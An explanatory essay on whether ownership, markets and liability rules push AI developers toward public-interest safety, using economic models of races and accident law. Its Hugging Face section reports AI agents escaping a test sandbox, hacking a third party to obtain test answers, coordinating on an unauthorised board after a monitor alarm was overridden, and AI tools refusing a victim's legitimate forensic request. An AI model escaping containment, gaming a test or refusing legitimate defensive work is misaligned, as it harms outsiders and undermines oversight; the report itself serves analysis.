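# Can ownership and liability make AI companies act in the public interest?

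## Why might an AI owner's self-interest serve the public?

Private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and their owners profit when the systems work well. When a system harms someone, a court can sometimes order the company to pay, a duty known as liability. Economists and legal scholars have argued for decades about when ownership and liability together lead a business to act as the public would want. They now debate the same question about AI, where the possible harms range from a biased hiring decision to a terrorist's biological weapon.

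A developer trains the model underlying an AI system. A deployer builds the model into a product or uses it directly, as a hospital does when it uses a model to read scans. One company can do both, or the work can be split among more than two. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with a law professor, Filan imagines one company that makes a large general model, another that adapts it to a particular task, and a third that sells the result. The operator is whoever decides how to build, release or run the system. Each of these companies also has owners.

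### What an owner owns

Economists split ownership into two rights, and the less obvious one is the right to decide. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, a revised Nobel lecture, starts from the fact that no contract covers everything. Somebody has to decide what the contract leaves open, and Hart defines the owner as the person with that right. Suppose a power plant opens next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention it. The mine's owner is free to deliver high-ash coal and can charge a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the plant had bought the mine, the plant's managers could have ordered the switch.

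Contracts for AI have the same kind of gap. A customer's agreement with a developer may set the price and hours of service, but it is unlikely to specify how long the developer tests the next version or what happens if an engineer notices something odd the day before release. Those decisions fall to the owner or managers who answer to the owner.

The other right is to the firm's net earnings, meaning what remains after it has paid everyone else. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann, 2006) defines a firm's owners as the people who have both this right and control of the firm. The two rights usually go together because people who run a firm but cannot keep its earnings have little reason to make those earnings large. Hansmann calls nonprofits ownerless because they separate the two rights. In an ordinary company, the shareholders hold both, even if their control amounts to little more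 than electing the directors and voting on a merger.

At the leading developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), owning a large share of the company does not necessarily bring control over it. After Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, Amazon and Google together held about 28% of the company (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Their shares carry no vote. The seven founders hold 12.6% of the equity and 50.1% of the voting power (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic IPO*), while a separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27% and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's at 26%, but only the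 foundation appoints the board. Anyone who appeals to "the owner's self-interest" therefore has to specify which owner, because a large investor can lose a fortune over a decision it had no vote on.

Shareholders also have limited liability, which Verstein defines in *Incorporating Responsibility* as not owing what their company owes. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares can lose at most $1,000, even if the company ends up owing billions. The same rule protects a company that owns another company. Hansmann points out that even if a parent runs a subsidiary as closely as one of its own departments, people with unpaid claims on the subsidiary cannot reach the parent's assets.

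Defenders of limited liability say that it helps the economy because investors know that buying a single share cannot cost them their life savings. Verstein thinks they are clearly right, and that the critics are right too. The critics point out that a lender who fears a company will fail can charge more interest, but a stranger whom the company injures never had a chance to set terms. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, analyzed the case of a single shareholder whose company could do more damage than it is worth. That shareholder spends too little on preventing accidents because part of the damage would fall on other people. Too much money also flows into dangerous industries, because a company can be worth owning even when it makes society as a whole worse off. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, lists AI among the technologies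 likely to make these problems worse, and notes that no general law requires companies to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

### The case for relying on owners

People handle risks fairly well when the risks are their own. Weil, the law professor in Filan's interview, gives the example of choosing whether to walk or drive to work. People weigh money, time and health, and mostly choose sensibly because they bear the consequences. Driving also endangers others. If drivers must compensate anyone they hit, they have a reason to consider that danger too, and to slow down, put the phone away or skip the trip.

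The same reasoning applies to a company that trains AI. If its owners gain from good results and pay for bad ones, they have the same reason as the public to check whether each precaution prevents more harm than it costs. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) makes one of the strongest cases for this approach. (Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.) Much of the case concerns who has the relevant knowledge. A regulator who writes a safety rule has to know which precaution to require, while liability leaves that decision to the company, whose staff understand the model better than any agency does.

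The advantage is greatest with dangers that nobody has yet identified. Rules are good at spreading known precautions but poor at getting anyone to look for new ones. A company that expects to pay for whatever goes wrong gains from each danger it finds and fixes early. It may also gain from waiting. Weil wants a lab that doubts a system's safety to hold it back for perhaps six months, until researchers have better tools for looking inside it. Weil attributes this benefit to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Under negligence, a company pays only if it fails to take reasonable care, so the well-known precautions would be enough to avoid liability.

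Weil argues that making a company pay for all the harm it causes would not smother innovation, because the company would give up only the projects whose risks exceed their benefits. This reasoning is sound if the company also collects the benefits, but often it does not.

### Costs that fall on strangers

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no part in the decision. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to do the bookkeeping for small businesses. While looking for a missing invoice, the agent occasionally gets into the computers of a supplier, who is neither a customer nor a user, and scrambles the records there. Another round of testing would cost the developer $2 million and spare suppliers $5 million in losses, a net gain to society of $3 million. But the developer wouldn't recover the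 $2 million, because the agent doesn't harm its customers' own records and they have no reason to pay extra. So the developer skips the testing. If the law makes the developer pay for the suppliers' losses, the testing saves it $3 million overall, and it goes ahead.

If the testing had cost $8 million, it would have been sensible to skip it and compensate the suppliers. Korinek and Balwit (2022) make the general point in *Aligned with Whom?* that society wants people to take externalities into account, which seldom means eliminating them. Their example of a positive externality is an AI tool that helps scientists make discoveries, which may be worth far more to the world than its developer earns from it. A developer who pays for every harm but collects only part of the benefit may do too little of this work. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly, with grants or prizes, while still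 charging developers for the harms.

### When neighbours can bargain

Liability is only one way to deal with an externality, and according to one famous argument, it makes no difference who is liable. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's land and eat the crops. He supposed that the damage grows with the herd, as follows.

| Steers in the herd | Crops lost in a year | Loss added by the last steer |
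|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

If the rancher must pay for crop damage, a third steer costs an extra $3, and the rancher keeps it only if it brings in more than that. If the rancher owes nothing, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd cut from three steers to two. A rancher who keeps the third steer turns that money down, so the steer still costs $3. The herd ends up the same size under either law, and the law affects only which neighbour ends up richer. Sometimes a fence is cheaper than the damage. Fencing costs $9 a year in the example, while four steers would eat $10 of crops, and neighbours who can bargain will discover that fencing saves money.

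Coase also objected to asking only how to restrain the party that does the damage. Keeping the cattle off hurts the rancher, just as banning the bookkeeping agent would hurt the businesses that rely on it. The task is to avoid the more serious harm.

The argument assumes that the law clearly assigns rights and that bargaining costs nothing. Coase called the second assumption very unrealistic. People have to discover whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If the bookkeeping agent threatened only three suppliers, they might manage all this, and could pay the developer $2 million for testing that saves them $5 million. If the same loss were spread over five million strangers, each would have only a dollar at stake, which is too little to justify negotiating a contract. Most would not know that the agent existed, and anyone who did would be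 better off letting the others pay. Where each person has a great deal at stake, they may lack the money to make a deal. Hart remarks, in a discussion of managers and investors, that Coase's result fails when one side cannot afford to buy the other off.

Coase thought that direct regulation might work better than bargaining for problems like factory smoke, which can affect a vast number of people. He added that officials are fallible and expensive too, and that it is sometimes best to do nothing. His most important point for AI is that when bargaining costs too much, the initial legal rights tend to stay in place. If the law lets developers impose a risk on strangers for free, no later bargain will correct it, so a rule that makes developers pay has to take the place of the bargain.

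A tax could have the same effect. Weil prefers liability for AI because officials can put a price on a ton of carbon but cannot easily measure how much risk a given laboratory decision adds, whereas the victims and culprits will often be identifiable after the harm. That prediction is more plausible for a scrambled database than for a gradual worsening of public debate.

### Whose goals does the system serve?

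Having to pay damages changes what an owner wants, but not necessarily what the AI system does. People who talk about "aligning AI" often conflate the two. Korinek and Balwit separate them by distinguishing direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of its effects on others, and socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects.

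Korinek and Balwit illustrate the difference with two invented developers. Ted builds a program to screen job applications. He wants no racial bias, so he leaves race out of the data, but the program infers it from names, addresses and schools and discriminates anyway. Ted meant well but failed to make the system do what he intended. Mark builds a program that keeps people on a social network by recommending things to them. It succeeds but also polarises their politics, and Mark carries on after finding out. The system works as intended, and the problem is Mark. They then change one detail so that the polarisation dismays Mark. The program and the harm are the same, but this is now a failure of direct alignment because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal.

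If Mark would otherwise carry on, liability can give him a reason to stop by making it expensive to continue. It gives Ted a reason to look harder for the fault, but whether he finds it depends on his engineering. Korinek and Balwit conclude that rules for operators are enough only if the operators comply perfectly with society's norms and the systems do exactly what the operators want. Because either condition can fail, they would have society impose some norms on AI systems directly, such as requiring a system that decides on loans to be free of bias.

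The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method can turn individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking, short of letting one person dictate it. Korinek and Balwit therefore define "society's goals" modestly. A system violates social alignment when it goes against choices on which people generally agree, such as saving lives. A company that wins customers with a better product hurts its rivals, but most societies accept that kind of harm. The scrambled records and the biased hiring violate even this modest standard.

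### Five conditions

For an owner's self-interest to track the public interest even in this modest sense, five things have to be true.

1. The harm becomes a cost to whoever decides. Lost customers can bring that about, and so can a lawsuit. Some harms reach the decision-maker by neither route, and Weil, for all his confidence in tort law, concedes that it cannot handle political disinformation.

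2. The victim can trace the harm to its source and prove it. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model for anyone to download, that Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and that OpenAI, feeling the pressure, hurries out a system that hurts someone. Meta had a part in that injury, but no court could plausibly hold it liable.

3. Whoever owes the damages can pay them. Limited liability stops the bill at the company's own assets, and a bad enough disaster would cost more than any company has.

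4. The decision-maker foresees the harm. As Weil says, the expectation of having to pay is what shapes a company's choices, and the award itself comes too late. Managers who underrate a danger will expect no bill. Korinek and Balwit add that operators are sometimes unaware of the harm their systems do and may have too little incentive to find out.

5. The person who pays can change what the system does. A deployer may have to pay for a flaw that only the developer can train out of the model, and Amazon could lose billions on its Anthropic shares without having had a vote. Even a developer with full control may not know what to change. Weil wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to build AI systems that would stay safe at any level of capability, and a company in that position can respond to the threat of damages only by doing more research or by holding the system back.

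## Do customers and competition reward safe AI?

Customers can penalize a company for an unsafe product by refusing to buy it. Suppose the bookkeeping agent damaged the records of the 10,000 small businesses that bought it, rather than their suppliers' records, and cost each business $500 on average. Each business would pay up to $500 more for an agent that left its records alone. If the extra testing costs $2 million, or $200 per customer, the developer can add $300 to the price and make money on it. The developer has this incentive even if nobody sues and no official knows what the testing involves.

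### Customers and outsiders

This works because the people at risk are also the people paying. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by whether they hurt a firm's customers or outsiders, meaning people who neither bought the product nor used it. Trout also sorts them by size, and counts a rare, sudden accident as catastrophic if it costs more than $100 million. The article gives these examples for AI:

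| | Hurts customers | Hurts outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted work |
| Rare and catastrophic | A coding agent puts a bug into a major platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

A smaller version of the last example happened in July 2026.

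In the simplest economic models, buyers know the risks and subtract the expected harm from what they will pay. A seller then gains by removing any danger when doing so costs less than the expected harm. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell concluded from such models that the market can partly or wholly replace liability for harm to customers. Some studies have found that tougher liability did little or nothing for product safety, as we would expect if customers were already demanding it, though the evidence is mixed. Competition can even produce too much safety when firms with nearly identical products overspend on it to take each other's customers.

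Hallucination, in which a model presents invented claims as fact, is a good example. It annoys ordinary users and keeps banks from trusting models with their core business, so a company that fixes it stands to win a lot of customers. Trout expects competition to lead companies to fund plenty of research on problems like this one, where safety and quality are hard to tell apart.

People who aren't a company's customers can't respond to harm by buying less from it. A factory's customers may never learn that it pollutes a river, and most of them don't live downstream. Preventing this kind of harm therefore depends much more on liability. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and the article recommends compulsory insurance, but the distinction between harm to customers and harm to outsiders comes from a much older economic literature on accidents.

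Liability law can turn a harm to outsiders into a cost for customers. If a court would make a business pay for harm its bookkeeping agent does to suppliers, that business has a reason to consider the suppliers when it chooses an agent. Competition can then reward companies whose agents avoid such harm.

### What buyers can see

Customers can reward safety only when they can judge it. People who use a chatbot every day can tell roughly how reliable it is, and they can look up reviews and hallucination scores. They are much less likely to know what the company does with their data, or to notice if a chatbot is slowly feeding a delusion. Trout thinks business customers find safety harder to judge, because the systems are complex, change quickly and learn from data that the buyer never sees. A seller's reputation can partly make up for this, but in the models Trout reviews, it helps less as competition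 increases.

Sellers can try to inform buyers about a product's safety by disclosing what they know or by paying an independent party to check it. Buyers have good reason to prefer the independent check, because a seller gains from making its product look safe. Neither method does much to protect people other than the buyer, since a buyer who learns that a product endangers strangers may buy it anyway.

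### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and was running them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. The agents got out onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face probably had the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

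METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later investigated the incident. It found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach, according to the company's own report, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In late May, one of its teams saw that models under test were reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised another alarm, and the staff on call decided to let the test continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

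The agents ran code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and copied four private code repositories. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that the agents reached some internal datasets, though Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI tools refused to help because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, so it ran a Chinese model on its own servers instead. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions two other victims, a customer of the company Modal Labs and a user of another service, and neither they nor Hugging Face had any part in the test.

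Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish a full record of what the agents did for researchers to study. He also asked for $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defences. By late July OpenAI had agreed to neither request, and Delangue had not sued, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. Delangue later said he believed OpenAI had meant no harm, and praised its help with the investigation.

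On September 29 a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI insists on "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party to the case and the nonprofit is not seeking damages, so the ruling will not compensate the victims even if OpenAI loses (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

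For *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) asked three experts to estimate the cost of the computing power OpenAI had used to investigate the hack by early August. They put it at between $4 million and $15 million, and Forlini considers $7 million a safe estimate. Some or all of that may have come out of the existing research budget. By Trout's account, OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, so $7 million is about 0.14% of that year's spending.

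The larger costs are harder to estimate. An OpenAI engineer said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", and Forlini expects OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect its share price when it goes public. That would be market discipline, though from investors rather than customers. The investigation is weaker evidence of market discipline, because a company has legal reasons to find out what happened when its agents do something that would be a felony for a human. Forlini reports no lost customers, and none of the money went to Hugging Face. Delangue may have valued OpenAI's cooperation more than damages, or judged the losses too small to fight over.

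### A name and a body of research in common

If all AI suppliers have the same fault, none of them loses much business over it. A customer who wanted to leave OpenAI over the breach would have had trouble finding a supplier with a clean record. Forlini reports that Anthropic checked its own logs after the news and found three cases of its agents doing the same kind of thing.

An accident at one company can hurt the whole industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against American nuclear power, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Trout argues that AI companies share a reputation in the same way. A developer that skimps on safety keeps all the savings, but a disaster would ruin its competitors too, so each developer has too little reason to be careful.

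American nuclear operators, who were in a similar position, began policing each other only after the accident at Three Mile Island, and with a federal regulator behind them. Their common interest also made them secretive. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. AI has so far had no accident on that scale, and the Hugging Face breach did not frighten investors away from the industry. Four months after the breach, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

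Good intentions don't solve the problem either. Suppose ten developers who care only about the public each try to decide whether a new kind of system is safe to release. The system is dangerous, and each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and this chance rises with every additional developer. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

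Companies also share the benefits of safety research, whether or not they want to. Suppose a reliable test for deception in AI models would cost $100 million to develop and would save each of five developers $40 million. Together they would save $200 million, twice the cost. But if the other four can copy the result, a company that pays for the research alone loses $60 million. Competition makes this worse because a company with a smaller market share has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Trout thinks companies will keep improving methods that make today's products better but neglect exploratory work on dangers that may never materialise.

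In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts said the field should give safety research "more" or "much more" priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that work on catastrophic risks is especially scarce. The evidence is fairly weak, because the experts gave opinions about priorities rather than measuring what companies spend.

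Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees an advantage in being copied by other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt Anthropic's published safety methods and feel pressure to match its good practices. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. If he is right, a developer can benefit from research it gives away, because the research attracts talented staff. This should work best for practices that recruits can see and care about. Amodei also acknowledges that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

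### A model of the race

AI companies are competing mostly for future profits. Trout notes that investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue, which makes sense only if they expect an enormous market. A startup that is losing money and falls behind may lose its backers within a year or two, whereas a catastrophe may never happen. Its managers therefore have good reason to worry more about competitors than about catastrophe.

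*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works. Capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is large, but skipping precautions does when *µ* is small.

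Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity: at 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams' choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick.

Take first a race in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. Against this, the team's own AI is now slightly more dangerous. That matters only if the team would have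 won anyway, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Additional teams are dangerous because the more rivals a team has, the less likely its own precautions are to matter. It therefore gives up less by dropping them, while gaining just as much.

If each team learns its own capability but nobody else's, a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by being reckless, because it probably won't win anyway. With two teams and *e* at 1, each sets its safety at half its capability. A strong team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, while a weak one with 0.5 chooses only 0.25, so if both teams are weak, the winner will be a reckless one.

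Finally, suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, that *e* is 1, and that the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing a level just below 0.2. That would give the runner-up almost a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.3 and accept a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race is the most dangerous.

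With *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Reducing enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk with five teams that know nothing from 60% to 20%. The other two patterns have exceptions. When skill matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners. When *µ* and *e* are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

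The model is too simple for its percentages to be forecasts. It has one race with one prize, whereas real developers release a new AI model every few months and can recover from losing a round. It also leaves out customers, who might refuse to buy a dangerous system, and courts, which could give every team a reason to choose more safety by making the winner pay extra for causing a disaster. The model is too optimistic in one respect, because a disaster is the worst possible outcome for its teams, while a real company can leave much of the damage to outsiders. Today's developers are probably closest to the case in the right-hand column, because they can test each other's released AI models and the leaders are close together.

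### Slowing down alone

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he said no particular incident prompted the delay. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, giving up part of such a small lead is a real concession.

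A profit-seeking company might also have chosen to delay. Anthropic did so partly to prevent theft of the model's trained parameters, which are among the most valuable things it owns. Amodei says a reputation for caution helps the company recruit, and it may also appeal to business customers. The delay affects only the first stage of training, so work on existing models can continue. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. Other news may have caused the rise, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's founders, who hold most of the votes, may also care about safety for its own sake.

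Amodei does not expect other companies to follow voluntarily. He wants a law that would require independent testing, place evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has kept up. Under such a law, a company could slow down without losing its place in the race, because its competitors would have to slow down too. Armstrong and colleagues likewise suggested agreements that would let teams choose more safety than they would alone. A sceptic might reply that leading companies often like rules that burden smaller competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this.

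Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) while trying to lead on safety, which encourages other companies to compete on both. Mowshowitz adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because America's lead over China is much shorter, Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

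Amodei wants his proposed law to leave liability in place. He says, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from being sued.

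## How do liability rules change the care a company takes?

Amodei favours negligence, the usual rule for accidents in American law. Strict liability is harsher, since even a careful company has to pay, but in the economists' basic model of accidents it doesn't make companies more careful than negligence does. The case for one rule over the other depends on what that model leaves out.

### Choosing how much to test

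Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, starts with somebody whose activity could hurt strangers, and who decides how much to spend on precautions. Call that spending *x*. More spending lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident, which would do harm *h*. Accidents therefore cost *p*(*x*)*h* on average, and the total cost to society is

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*.

The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible, which usually means leaving some accidents unprevented.

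Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that could do $100 million of damage to outsiders. The chance of this is 10% without testing, 4% with $2 million of testing, and 3% with $6 million of testing. The table gives the average costs in millions of dollars, and the last three columns show how much of the cost the company pays under each rule.

| Testing | Expected harm | Cost to society | Company's cost, no liability | Company's cost, strict liability | Company's cost, negligence |
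|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Society does best with $2 million of testing. With no liability, the company does none, because it would pay for the tests and only outsiders would gain. Under strict liability it pays for both the tests and the harm, so its costs match society's and it spends $2 million.

The negligence column assumes that a court would count $2 million of testing as reasonable care. A company that spends less pays for any accident, while one that spends $2 million pays only for its tests. Spending $6 million would cost the company another $4 million and save it nothing, so it spends $2 million under this rule too. The economist John Prather Brown proved in 1973 that both rules lead to the best level of care, as long as courts set the standard correctly.

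In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the example, it would be negligent to skip the first $2 million of testing, which prevents $6 million of expected harm, but not the next $4 million, which would prevent only $1 million. Judges don't usually do this arithmetic, but Shavell thinks that courts generally weigh risks against burdens in this way, intuitively and with an eye to fairness.

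### What a court has to find out

Courts need less information to apply strict liability than negligence. They have to establish that the company caused the harm and how large the harm was. To apply negligence, they also have to find out what precautions the company took, what others were available, what those would have cost, and how much they would have reduced the risk. This is manageable when a court is deciding how fast somebody should have driven, but a court would have much less evidence for deciding how long a developer should have tested a new kind of model.

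If the court sets the standard too low, companies will take too little care. They would do no testing, for example, if the court accepted that as reasonable. Setting the standard too high does less damage. Suppose the court demanded $6 million of testing, but the company could instead spend $2 million on testing and pay for any accidents, for the same average total cost. The company would then ignore any standard that cost more than $6 million to meet. But when companies cannot predict the standard, they tend to take too much care in order to protect themselves from a mistaken verdict, as Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*.

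Some kinds of care also leave no evidence. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. No court can find this out, so a driver who cares only about avoiding a finding of negligence has no reason to do it. A court could count the tests a developer ran, but it would struggle to tell how carefully the engineers read the results. Under strict liability, the company still has a reason to read them carefully, because it saves money whenever it prevents an accident.

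### Whether to release at all

So far the company has decided only how carefully to release the agent. It also decides whether to release it and how many copies to sell, which economists call its level of activity. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, compared how the two rules affect both decisions and found that they differ in their effect on the level of activity.

Suppose the release is worth $5 million, all of which goes to the company. Even with the best amount of testing, it costs society $6 million, made up of $2 million for testing and $4 million in expected harm to outsiders, so it shouldn't happen. Under strict liability, the company would pay for both, so it would expect to lose $1 million and would cancel the release. Under negligence, it would pay for the testing but owe nothing for accidents, so it would go ahead and make a profit of $3 million, leaving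 outsiders to bear the expected harm.

A court could avoid this result by treating the release itself as negligent. Courts seldom judge whether or how much people should do something, perhaps because they would have to know how much people gain from it. For example, a court can easily decide that a dog should be on a leash, but would find it much harder to decide how many walks are too many.

When a company sells many copies of a product, strict liability limits sales by adding the expected harm to the price. Suppose a program costs $10 a copy to make, including all reasonable precautions, and does another $4 of harm to strangers on average. In a competitive market, strictly liable companies would charge $14. Someone who valued the program at $12 wouldn't buy it, which is the right result because its full cost, including the harm, is $14. Under negligence, companies that took reasonable precautions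 wouldn't have to pay for the harm, so the price would be $10 and that person would buy the program.

The difference between strict liability and negligence is small for products that rarely hurt anyone after reasonable precautions. It is large for activities that remain dangerous, and American courts apply strict liability to some of these, such as blasting. But they generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that it be uncommon. Under that requirement, the legal case for applying strict liability to AI agents would weaken as more people used them, even if each agent stayed just as dangerous and the total harm grew.

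### When most victims never collect

The calculations above assume that the company pays for every accident it is liable for. Suppose instead that only one claim in four succeeds. Under strict liability, a company that does no testing now expects to pay $2.5 million in damages. If it spends $2 million on testing, it expects to pay $1 million in damages, for a total of $3 million. So it stops testing, and the expected harm rises from $4 million to $10 million. The release worth $5 million, which strict liability would have stopped if every claim succeeded, now earns an expected profit of $2.5 million.

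The remedy is to multiply the damages by four. The company would then pay $400 million for one in four $100 million accidents and nothing for the rest, an average of $100 million per accident. Its costs would again match those in the table, so it would go back to spending $2 million on testing. In general, if a fraction *q* of claims succeeds, the right multiplier is 1/*q*.

When some claims fail, negligence gives a company more reason to take care than strict liability does. In the example, a company that skipped the tests under negligence would save $2 million but expect to pay $2.5 million in damages, so it would keep testing even without a multiplier. It would stop only if fewer than one claim in five succeeded, compared with one in three under strict liability. The thresholds differ because a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages under negligence, but only reduces what it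 owes under strict liability.

Some victims never collect damages because they don't know what hurt them. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine an AI system that helps a thief steal somebody's bank login. The victim may never discover that the thief used AI, let alone which system. Other losses are too small to sue over. Shavell describes a $100 loss that is certain to happen unless the company spends $1, which would cut the chance to 1%. If suing costs $200, the victim won't sue, so the company doesn't spend the $1. Shavell also cites several estimates that the legal and administrative costs of lawsuits come to at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

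Sometimes victims know what kind of product hurt them but not who made it. Suppose scammers make equal use of four companies' voice-cloning tools, and nobody can tell which tool produced a particular call. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it probably caused the harm. Each company is only 25% likely to have caused it, so none of them pays. Courts have sometimes responded by charging each company in proportion to its share of the market. This compensates the victims but gives each company a weak incentive to make its tool safer, because a company whose safeguards stopped most scammers would pay as much as a competitor with the same sales and no safeguards.

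In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell would ordinarily allow extra damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, because the multiplier is meant to make up for missing claims. A firm should pay more than the harm it caused if it dumped toxic waste at night, but not if everyone could see its accident. If every claim succeeded and courts still awarded five times the loss, the company in the example would spend $6 million on testing, although the last $4 million prevents only $1 million of harm. It would also abandon any release worth less than $21 million.

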